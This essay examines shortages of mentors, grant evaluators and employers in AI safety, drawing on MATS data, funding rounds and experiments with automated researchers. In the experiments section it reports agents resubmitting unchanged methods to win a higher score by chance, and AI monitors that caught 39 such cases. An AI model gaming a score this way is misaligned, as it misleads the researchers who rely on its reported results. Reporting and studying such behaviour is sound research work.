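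Employers could use anonymous work tests and ask for references only afterwards. Suppose 200 people apply and 20 have a trusted reference. If the employer looks at references first, the other 180 have almost no chance. If it gives everyone a one-hour test and spends 15 minutes marking each one, it needs 50 hours to find the 20 highest scorers, whoever they know. It could then call referees for those who have them and offer the rest a short paid trial. Applicants would spend 200 hours in total on the test, so the employer should first say plainly what experience it requires.

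Tests can favour insiders too, as Muehlhauser suspected one Open Philanthropy test had done in 2018. Employers also report that AI tools have made written applications a poor guide to how clearly someone thinks, so candidates might have to take tests under supervision. One of Muehlhauser's commenters suggested setting a minimum standard and choosing at random among those who pass. This would stop connections from deciding between similar candidates, but it would also discard any real information about who is better.

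Outside reviewers could help most where a funder's own staff have similar backgrounds. A former congressional aide could score policy proposals, and a statistician could score evaluations of AI models, before either learned what the staff thought. The funder would not have to follow their advice. But if it recorded the disagreements, funded a few of the proposals that only the outsiders liked, and reviewed the results two years later, it would find out whether it had been missing good projects.

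Employers could test their trust in references in a similar way, by recording which recruits had a connection to the organisation and comparing their later work with that of the others. Recruits without a connection would tend to do better, since those who get through such a selective process are probably unusually good. If those recruits did no better, employers would have less reason to think they had been turning away strong candidates.

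## Whether AI tools reduce the need for supervisors

AI tools could affect the shortage of supervisors in three ways. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human help, might do work that a senior researcher would otherwise give to a junior. Other tools might reduce the time mentors spend on each newcomer, and language models might help evaluators read applications.

Suppose a senior researcher has ten hours a week for checking other people's work. Checking a junior's experiments takes two hours, and checking an agent that does the same amount of research takes one. The senior can supervise five juniors, or run ten agents and get twice as much done. Agents would therefore let the field produce more research with the same supervisors, but they leave the senior little reason to take on a junior except to train them. If tools instead cut the checking time for each junior to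 an hour and 40 minutes, the senior can supervise six. Faster reading of applications could fill the existing places with better people and let funders consider more proposals, but it doesn't add places.

### Who benefits from coding agents

In the late-2025 interviews, MATS heard that senior engineers get much more out of coding agents than juniors do. An experienced engineer notices when an agent's code is badly designed and tells it what to change. Juniors often accept the code uncritically, and somebody later has to rewrite it. An agent can therefore make a junior faster and still take up the supervisor's time.

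Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and to want more people with research taste and strategic judgement who could direct AI systems. MATS concluded that automation may raise the standard for newcomers. This is only a forecast, and employers who already preferred experienced staff may have found it easy to believe. But some teams at AI companies said their way of working had already "completely changed" in three years.

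MATS now tests applicants for some of these skills. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by an applicant to the autumn 2026 programme, describes a coding test on writing good evaluations of language models' output and another test on deciding which hypotheses to follow up. The applicant had no machine learning experience on their résumé and scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, apparently a low score, but still got a place with OpenAI's safety team. Mentors therefore still take on some newcomers to the subject, though this one had already written or co-written three papers in other fields.

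### Two experiments with automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could train a model out of known kinds of bad behaviour, a task with a clear measure of success. The ten failures they chose included deception, giving way to a user's mistaken belief, and obeying a harmful request in disguise. For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on a small open-weight model and reading one another's results. Each method was scored on benchmarks, and a hidden test checked whether the improvement carried over to new examples. For all ten failures, training with the agents' top-scoring method improved the model's performance on the hidden test.

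Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while a researcher cost $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers had one attempt and no chance to improve it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Scores depend partly on luck, so the best of 150 looks better than it is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Stronger researchers with more time might also have had better ideas.

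Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. For this kind of task, a mentor's initial suggestion to a newcomer seems to add little. But people had already chosen the failures and benchmarks and set the rules. Chen and colleagues propose that people keep doing this, while agents search for promising methods that people then refine. Chen was a fellow in Anthropic's programme, so the study also shows that a fellow can still do useful research by building and directing agents.

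*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on a task with no score to improve. It gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, so they couldn't look up the findings. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own model use, and GPUs for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

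The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty GPU set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the project's collaborators, most of whom had expected the agents to get stuck in endless errors. The agents' research decisions were much worse. They dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after small and inconclusive tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, even though neither paper met the agent's own standard.

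Two questions are a small sample, and the graders had already answered them in their own way and knew that an AI system had written the papers. However, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way. They plan further runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, so the result may soon be out of date.

Since both studies used Opus 4.8, the difference in results probably comes largely from the tasks. An agent with a score to improve can try 150 methods and keep the best. Without a score, somebody has to decide whether a failed test means the idea is wrong or the test was too small, which is the kind of question a newcomer asks a mentor. Agents can therefore already do some of the work of Iterators, the people who run experiments within an existing agenda, but they still need someone with good judgement to direct them. So far,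 agents reduce the need for juniors more than the need for supervisors.

### How many people one mentor can supervise

AI reviewers could save mentors time by giving fellows comments before each weekly meeting. The AI reviewers that Kirgis and colleagues used found many of the same weaknesses in the agents' papers as the human experts did. But the reviewers listed the most serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight, adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed a new approach. A newcomer could easily make the same mistake, so a mentor would still have to point out which objection mattered. Since both papers were poor, it's also unclear whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

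Mentors may also spend any time they save on checking more results. Suppose a mentor spends half an hour a week on a fellow's code and drafts, half an hour on their results and an hour on what to do next. If AI tools take over the code and drafts but the fellow runs twice as many experiments, checking the results takes an hour and the total is still two hours. The fellow gets more done, but the mentor has no extra time for another fellow. Neither experiment measured whether mentors with AI tools can take on more people.

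AI systems can do some of the checking too. Chen and colleagues used one to read the agents' code before each method ran, and others to look for cheating afterwards. These caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. A person who spent 15 minutes on each method would have needed about 400 hours. The checking was fairly easy, however, because the benchmarks already defined success and the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

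Alignment research also includes important tasks with no such measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on these tasks could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. People might then wrongly conclude that a dangerous system is safe. If this argument is right, more automated research on these tasks means more work for the few experts who might find the errors. The problems that Soares and Wentworth consider central are probably of this kind, so AI tools may reduce the shortage of supervisors least for research on those problems.

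### Screening applications with language models

People who run fellowships are usually very sceptical about letting language models review CVs, though some make an exception for rejecting obviously unsuitable applicants, according to a footnote in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Zurek had heard that using the models more widely doesn't work very well, but she calls this evidence anecdotal.

MATS, however, gave AI tools a much larger role in choosing fellows for its summer 2026 programme. A language model screened all the applications, and further scores given by models then largely determined who reached the mentors. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied, 1,991 passed the first screen and 804 reached the mentors, who ranked 189 as people they might take. MATS made 126 offers. If a person would have spent ten minutes on each of the 1,399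 applicants who never reached a mentor, the screening saved about 233 hours.

The language model also advised mentors on whether to consider each applicant. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares this advice with the mentors' decisions on 9,143 applications. Most applicants submitted several of these, each to a different mentor or group of mentors.

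| Model's advice | Applications | Ranked by the mentor | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 2,058 | 122 | 5.9% |
| Weakly in favour | 6,282 | 129 | 2.1% |
| Against | 803 | 6 | 0.7% |

When the model advised against an applicant, it was rarely wrong by the mentors' standards, but skipping all of those applications would have saved the mentors only 9% of the reading. Reading only the applications that the model strongly favoured would have saved 77%, but the mentors would have missed more than half of the people they ranked. The mentors also saw the advice before deciding, which may have made them agree with it more often. The figures exclude applicants rejected at earlier stages, so they don't show how many good applicants the models removed.

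The model-graded score predicted mentors' choices moderately well. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* looks at applicants for experimental research who reached the mentors. A randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score had almost no relationship with performance among 87 people who took a separate work test designed by Anthropic, but all 87 had already done well in the selection, which makes a relationship harder to find.

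MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compared how well automated and human review scores predicted mentors' later ratings of fellows. A simple version of the automated résumé review explained about 5% of the variation in those ratings, while human reviewers' scores explained 16% to 18%. The comparison covered only 145 fellows from two earlier programmes and left out most of the scoring system that MATS used in 2026, so it isn't a fair test of that system. Mentors had not yet rated the 2026 fellows.

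Human reviewers do not predict much either. In an unsigned analysis from May 2026, MATS (2026) found that everything in the applications together accounted for 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the programme. Applications may contain little more for a better reader, human or automated, to find. Applicants use language models too, and MATS found signs that reviewers marked down text that seemed AI-written, although it had no explicit policy on this.

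Automated screening could at least tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for technology projects with a social purpose, tried automated screening for a year, and the results agreed well with human judgement. But according to its *Did AI Get It Right?*, staff thought only 63% of the overall explanations for rejection were clear and accurate enough to send to applicants.

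Reading the application may be the less important part of evaluating a grant. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, an evaluator of grants for research on AI systems that accept correction says they often learn more from who the applicant is than from the application. Most applicants write to persuade, and the evaluator expects many to lie. A language model could summarise the proposals quickly, but the evaluator would still have to find out whether each applicant had done good work before. Fellowships have the same difficulty. For its winter 2027 programme, MATS still has mentors review and rank the applicants who reach them, often after interviews.

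### If juniors lose the work they learn from

Today's mentors mostly learned to judge research by doing it, starting with experiments that someone else had chosen. If AI agents run those experiments instead of juniors, employers save money now but may have fewer people able to supervise in five years. In the earlier formula for mentor growth, halving the number of people each mentor trains reduces growth from 17% to about 9% a year. Each employer also has a reason to leave the training to others, since a trained junior may go to work somewhere else.

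This would happen only if juniors need to do the routine work themselves to learn, and perhaps they don't. A junior who directs five agents has to choose questions, spot mistakes and decide when to give up on an idea, which is closer to a mentor's job than writing code is. They may also see the results of 50 experiments in the time it once took to run ten, and so develop research taste sooner. But employers told MATS that many juniors accept whatever the agents produce, and a junior who does that learns very little from the 50 experiments.

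A fellowship could test whether working without AI agents helps juniors learn to catch errors. It could ask a random half of its fellows to do the first month's work without agents. At the end, it could give everyone the same flawed AI-written study and count the serious errors each person found. If the half that had worked without agents found many more, mentors would have a reason to keep some routine work for juniors even when an agent could do it more cheaply.

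### Training when there may be little time

Training mentors also becomes less valuable if AI systems may soon do most research, or if a catastrophe may come first. Suppose that training a new mentor takes 300 hours of senior researchers' time over three years, and that the mentor then saves them 200 hours a year. If human supervision matters for another ten years, the mentor saves 1,400 hours. If it matters for only four more years, the mentor saves 200 hours, 100 fewer than the training took. The hours saved equal the hours spent four and a half years after training begins.

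Nobody knows which case applies. If the two are equally likely, the average gain is still 500 hours, because the gain in the long case is much larger than the loss in the short one. An hour of research may be worth more when little time is left, but in this example it would have to be worth more than 11 times as much to make the training a bad bet. The average gain would be smaller if AI systems became good at supervising beginners within a few years, since the field would then need fewer human mentors even if it had plenty of time.

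MATS still favours long-term training. It argues that rapid change and the shortage of senior time make it a priority to develop people who can work more and more independently and eventually mentor others. It expects such people to set better agendas and help the field respond faster. This view is unsurprising from an organisation that runs a training programme, but the experiments give it some support. The agents could already do the engineering but lacked research judgement.

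Others put more weight on using people who are already trained. Zurek thinks new research programmes would still do a lot of good if they recruited more senior people or trained people for jobs that remain hard to fill. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* argued that, if the field urgently needs to grow, employers should consider recruiting jointly and keeping lists of candidates who have passed a selection process. These measures could work within months, and they take much less of senior researchers' time than training someone from scratch.

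Another risk of specialised training is that the job changes before the trainee is ready. Zurek thinks more programmes in AI security would probably be valuable, but that this depends on what happens to cybersecurity work now that models such as Anthropic's Mythos are so capable. She would like someone to forecast this well.

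## What the argument changed in how people are recruited and funded

If a lack of mentors, evaluators and employers holds the field back, attracting more beginners achieves little on its own. Since 2019 many programmes have tried to help people who are already trying to enter the field. Some have added capacity, so more people do useful work, but others have only shifted the wait to a later stage, so that someone who used to wait for a mentor now waits for a grant or a job.

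### More mentors and more places

MATS has published enough figures to show how it grew.

| | Winter 2023–24 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 429 | 2,203 |
| Fellows | 63 | about 120 |
| Mentors | 23 | about 100 |
| Applicants per place | 7 | 18 |
| Fellows per mentor | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The number of mentors more than quadrupled while the number of fellows roughly doubled. Mentors sometimes share a group of fellows, so the last row exaggerates the change, but MATS clearly grew by recruiting more mentors rather than by giving each one more fellows. If research managers had freed a lot of mentors' time, one might have expected each mentor to take more fellows. In summer 2026, 100 mentors could have taken 270 people at 2.7 fellows each, but they ranked only 189 applicants as possible fellows. Mentors' time may therefore no longer be the main limit on MATS's size.

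Training more people also takes money. When MATS was raising funds for 2026, Kidd estimated that each additional fellow would cost $40,800. He wanted to expand the summer and winter cohorts from 100 fellows to 120 and add a third cohort in the autumn. If the autumn cohort were as large as the others, MATS would train 360 people a year instead of 200. The extra 160 would cost about $6.5 million, less than 1% of what Coefficient plans to give to AI safety in 2026.

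The autumn cohort went ahead, and MATS (2026) described the move to three fellowships a year as a way to expand capacity. The weekly stipend has hardly changed since winter 2023–24, but the computing budget has grown. MATS offered each summer fellow $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks, or $1,000 a week. The autumn budget is $8,000 a month, nearly twice that rate, so a fellow's experiments can now cost more than the fellow's stipend.

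On the earlier estimate, mentors' time adds roughly $13,800 per fellow, bringing the total to about $55,000. Each person MATS adds to the field therefore costs about $275,000 if 20 of every 100 fellows would otherwise have stayed out, or about $110,000 if 50 would have. A funder needs to know which of these is closer to the truth to judge whether a fellowship is cheaper than other ways of adding researchers.

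There is some evidence that MATS helped people past the mentorship bottleneck and that they then reached the next one. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows about obstacles to a career in alignment at the start and end of the program. A lack of mentorship was among the obstacles that shrank most, while funding became a bigger one. By the end, more than 60% also saw their publication record as an obstacle. Funding may have become a bigger concern simply because the fellows' stipends were running out.

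MATS's extension delays that next step. According to MATS (2026), about 75% of fellows continue their research with full funding for another 6 to 12 months. Fellows qualify if their mentor endorses them and reviewers who don't know their names approve their work. With 360 fellows a year and an average extension of nine months, about 200 people would be in the extension at any time, which is a lot for a field of perhaps 1,000 to 3,000.

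The extra months are useful if fellows still have much to learn, and they give employers the longer observation period they asked for. But some fellows may stay mainly because they have no job to go to. The extension also depends less on mentors. MATS found research managers more helpful in the spring 2024 extension than in the main programme, largely because mentors were less involved and fellows had to be more independent.

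MATS says it exists to solve the "talent pipeline bottleneck", so the argument evidently shaped its aims. Whether the argument also caused MATS to grow is less clear. Applications to MATS increased fivefold and donors' budgets also grew, so a good fellowship would probably have expanded anyway.

Fewer programmes try to recruit people who could supervise others soon after joining. Kidd wanted to start a one-to-two-year residency for senior researchers, which could add mentors sooner than training beginners would. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists several organisations that advise experienced people on moving into the field, including Successif and High Impact Professionals. Zurek thinks the field still lacks a way to reach large numbers of such people, give them relevant experience and pass them on to employers.

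### Borrowed evaluators and small grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses temporary evaluators, which lets a donor give away money without hiring permanent staff. Twelve people evaluated grants for Tallinn in 2025, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The round recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations, with 86% going to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. This averages $2.8 million per evaluator and $380,000 per organisation. One of SFF's rounds in 2021 distributed $9.6 million.

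This adds evaluation capacity, but SFF gets much of it from people the field already needs for other work. Soares was one of the evaluators in 2025. If he spends 100 hours on grants, he has 100 fewer for research or for running MIRI. That may be worthwhile, because a few weeks of his time help to direct millions of dollars, but it doesn't increase the number of people with his knowledge.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has also widened its search for evaluators. Its 2025 round had a separate Fairness Track, whose evaluators included the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. For 2026, SFF publicly asked for suggestions of new evaluators, including people who know about AI monopolies or inclusion in AI governance. This partly answers the complaint that the same circle judges everyone, but some of the new evaluators will work on other causes, since the 2026 round also covers climate change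 and animal welfare.

SFF was using temporary evaluators by 2021, so the complaints that Hazell and Muehlhauser made in 2026 can't have prompted the practice. Alfrink's 2019 post came earlier, but that alone doesn't show that it had any influence.

Regranting goes further by letting an individual choose grants with someone else's money. Manifund's regrantors can receive more than $100,000 each. According to the grants directory Granted AI, many of those chosen for 2025 had earlier received regrants themselves, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo. Regranting may have turned some recipients into evaluators, although people like Hobbhahn already had demanding jobs.

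Other schemes try to make small grants quicker. Manifund's *Find funding fast* says that some AI safety funders take months to decide while others take days. Before the argument about vetting, Effective Altruism Grants, the CEA programme that later struggled to manage its grants, had asked for short applications because long ones seemed too much work for small, speculative projects. Its staff found that short applications disadvantaged projects that were hard to describe briefly, so they asked some applicants for more information.

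Short application forms mainly save applicants' time. If 300 people each spend two hours applying instead of ten, they save 2,400 hours in total. The funder still has to find out whether the people it likes can do the work.

In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024), Scott Alexander said his small-grants programme, ACX Grants, had passed on several AI alignment proposals because he couldn't fully evaluate them. The next year he funded 42 of 654 applications across all subjects, or 6.4%. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) again lists a lack of deep enough evaluation as one reason for rejecting good ideas, along with conflicts of interest and a lack of money. A new fund can therefore give applicants another place to apply without doing much about the shortage of people who can evaluate their proposals.

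### A public database and its first million dollars

The clearest case of the argument leading to a new project is grantmaking.ai, a public database of people and organisations seeking AI safety funding. *We’re building grantmaking.ai* (2026) cites Hazell's account of the shortage of grantmakers as a reason for creating it. Each project has a profile listing its funding needs, and reviewers can publish their opinions of the project. An applicant doesn't have to explain the same project to five funders, and a new donor can see what experienced evaluators think.

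Funders could avoid repeating work by publishing their investigations of projects. If five funders each spend six hours investigating a project, they spend 30 hours in total. If one publishes its six-hour investigation and the other four each need two hours to check it, the total falls to 14. But if the first funder makes a mistake, the others might all repeat it.

One reader, Ethan Cole, similarly worried that reviewers would follow the first few comments or favour familiar names. He suggested collecting their views privately before showing them the discussion. The team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for the first round. It also acknowledged that public criticism could harm applicants and that projects might compete for popularity.

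To test the platform, its team offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Brooks (2026) explained on 29 June, in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, that the three reviewers aimed to make all decisions by 28 July. The team set aside $100,000 of this money for the best commenters to give away. If the other $900,000 were given in grants averaging $20,000, there would be 45 recipients. Habryka thought it took five to ten hours to investigate a stranger. At that rate, checking those 45 alone would take 225 to 450 hours, or 75 to 150 hours for each reviewer in a month. The reviewers would have to work almost full-time on the round, check less thoroughly or choose many people they already knew.

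One of the three reviewers is Kidd, who runs MATS and is a Manifund regrantor, so the round still depended partly on someone busy with both mentoring and grants. The budgets for commenters are more likely to increase the number of evaluators, because a stranger can earn one by reviewing projects well in public. The team hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the first round went well, which would require many more good reviewers.

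Mckiev, answering questions under the announcement, told a potential applicant that there seemed to be plenty of money and not enough great applicants. But thezvi had found more good applications than SFF could fund in 2025. Both could be right, since SFF was choosing among organisations that could each use hundreds of thousands of dollars, while grantmaking.ai was looking for small projects, often by individuals.

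### More employers and people to run them

Trained people also need somewhere to work. Several incubators, including Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and the Constellation Incubator, now help founders of AI safety organisations. They can create jobs, whereas a fellowship by itself only adds trained people. To show that they do, they could report how many people the organisations they supported still employ after two years, and how many of the founders would have gone ahead without help.

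Research fellowships also create some employers. MATS says its alumni have co-founded more than 30 organisations and research teams. If these averaged five employees, they would provide about 150 jobs, compared with more than 500 researchers who have been through MATS. Hobbhahn says Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without the programme. He is in a good position to know, but MATS uses his statement in its advertising, which is unlikely to feature founders who would have gone ahead anyway.

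In autumn 2026 MATS added a track for founders and field-builders. It responds to the kind of problem Zurek described, that people without a research background find it hard to gain the credibility founders need. The track appeared at about the same time as her review, so the review probably didn't cause it. The first cohort began in late September, too recently to have produced lasting organisations.

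Programmes for generalists are also new. Zurek became a field-builder through a special track of the Astra Fellowship and had high hopes for another programme, the Generator Residency. Running a fellowship can give people similar experience. Former MATS staff have gone on to refound Astra and to manage Anthropic's external partnerships on AI safety. MATS has to replace them, but the field gains if they help train more people in their new jobs than they would have at MATS.

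The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, tries to find founders for other people's ideas. Its Launch Sequence invites proposals from people who don't expect to carry them out, and pays $10,000 for each one it publishes. Staff develop the plan, introduce it to donors and help to find a leader. Recruiting that leader still takes much the same work as active grantmaking.

### Changing how people apply

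Some proposals would make better use of existing places without adding any. In summer 2026, about 63 people whom a MATS mentor might have taken received no offer. Zurek would like fellowships to refer such applicants to other fellowships. This would take little extra work, because many application forms already let people agree to share their details with other employers.

Suppose 30 of the 63 would do well in another fellowship. If that fellowship has 30 empty places, referring them adds 30 fellows. If it is full, they can only displace other applicants, and the gain is the difference in quality between the two groups. Since Zurek found that many fellowships leave places empty, referrals would probably add some fellows.

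One of several other proposals from MATS's late-2025 interviews was for mentors to give every departing fellow a structured evaluation of their research taste, speed, communication and independence. MATS thought this could greatly reduce employers' uncertainty. A written evaluation could also reach employers who would never have called the mentor.

Mentors may start to praise everyone. If a mentor rates all six of their fellows 9 out of 10, an employer learns little about any of them. A programme could show employers the mentor's average rating, or ask mentors which fellows they would hire themselves. MATS already collects mentors' ratings, so it could check whether the highest-rated fellows do better work two years later.

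Another proposal was four-week work trials, which some organisations thought would let them assess four to five times as many candidates as longer fellowships do. A supervisor with six hours a week for 12 weeks could give two hours a week to each of three fellows for the whole period, or to each of nine people for four weeks. Assessing four to five times as many people, or 12 to 15, would leave only five or six of the supervisor's 72 hours for each.

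A month may be too short to judge research ability, given how long Open Philanthropy needed to identify a good analyst in its 2018 trials. Short trials would also produce less research, and people with jobs might struggle to take a month off. Short trials seem most useful to an employer that has money and an open post but doesn't know whom to hire. If there is no open post, more people get a trial but are still turned away.

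Placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks is more likely to add capacity, because people there can do some of the supervision. The interviewees thought this would help future policy staff far more than an isolated research project. They suggested that technical fellows practice on a large shared codebase, which would prepare them to work at companies but require experienced engineers to review their work.

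In summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time. Previously, each mentor or group had run its own review. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* found that the switch didn't dramatically change men's and women's relative chances of getting in. In the cohort before the switch, 9.3% of male applicants and 10.2% of female applicants got a place.

### The case for more outreach

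The field still has reason to look for new people, because a larger pool can improve selection. MATS's growth gives an idea of how much. If ability is normally distributed and MATS always picks the best applicants, going from accepting 63 of 429 to accepting 120 of 2,203 raises the average fellow's ability by almost half a standard deviation. Real selection is less accurate. MATS's analysis of how well applications predict mentors' ratings implies a correlation between 0.28 and 0.58, which reduces the gain to about 0.13 to 0.27 standard deviations, if later applicants were as good as earlier ones. This may be an underestimate, because applications should be more predictive among all applicants than among those already selected as fellows.

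Extra applicants are therefore worth having, but a fivefold increase brings only a modest improvement unless a few people are far better than the rest. The case for outreach is stronger when it brings in people the field can't easily train itself. The Fields Medallist Jacob Tsimerman is founding a Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027, according to *Open Thread 451*. These mathematicians will need to learn about AI safety, but they already know how to do research, and many have probably supervised students. If 30 join and half can supervise others within two years, the field gains 15 mentors, equal to 15% of the number in a recent MATS cohort.

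Some outreach also trains the people who do it. Organisers of university groups gain experience of running programmes long before they get a job in the field, and Zurek considers them especially promising hires. Until spring 2026, Kairos supported these groups with only three employees. But most organisers still want to become researchers, so the groups may do less to relieve the shortage of field-builders than one would expect from their number.

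Richard Ngo directed $100,000 to Apart Research, which runs research events for newcomers in many countries. In a comment published by Manifund, he said that building a culture of hands-on experiments was probably the best way to do AI safety outreach. Unlike attending a talk, finishing a small experiment gives a newcomer something to show an employer.

Outreach can also lead people to jobs that don't depend on the field's mentors or funders. A law student who becomes interested in AI risk and joins a government agency takes no fellowship place and needs no grant. The small pipeline with 500 supervised places leaves these people out, so it understates the value of reaching them.

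Outreach can also be hard on the people it leaves without a role. A clinical psychologist interviewed 14 people fairly new to AI safety and found that only two had a financially stable job in the field, although many had made numerous applications. In September 2026 Alexander listed new openings for founders, mathematicians and employees of AI companies, but admitted he was still working out a good answer for everyone else. He suggested that they write to their representatives, join protest groups or donate, among other things. A campaign that tells students to apply for research fellowships adds to the 18 people already competing for each place at MATS. A campaign that asks political organisers to use skills they already have may avoid adding to that competition.

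Funders and programmes have said more about adding mentoring, evaluation and employment than about how they divide their effort between these later stages and outreach. MATS called its third yearly cohort an expansion of capacity, but it was also widening its intake. In the same announcement, it asked readers to pass the advertisement on and invited people whom traditional routes might overlook. No major funder seems to have published how much it spends on outreach compared with the later stages, so the new programmes show that the later stages grew, but not that outreach shrank to pay for them.
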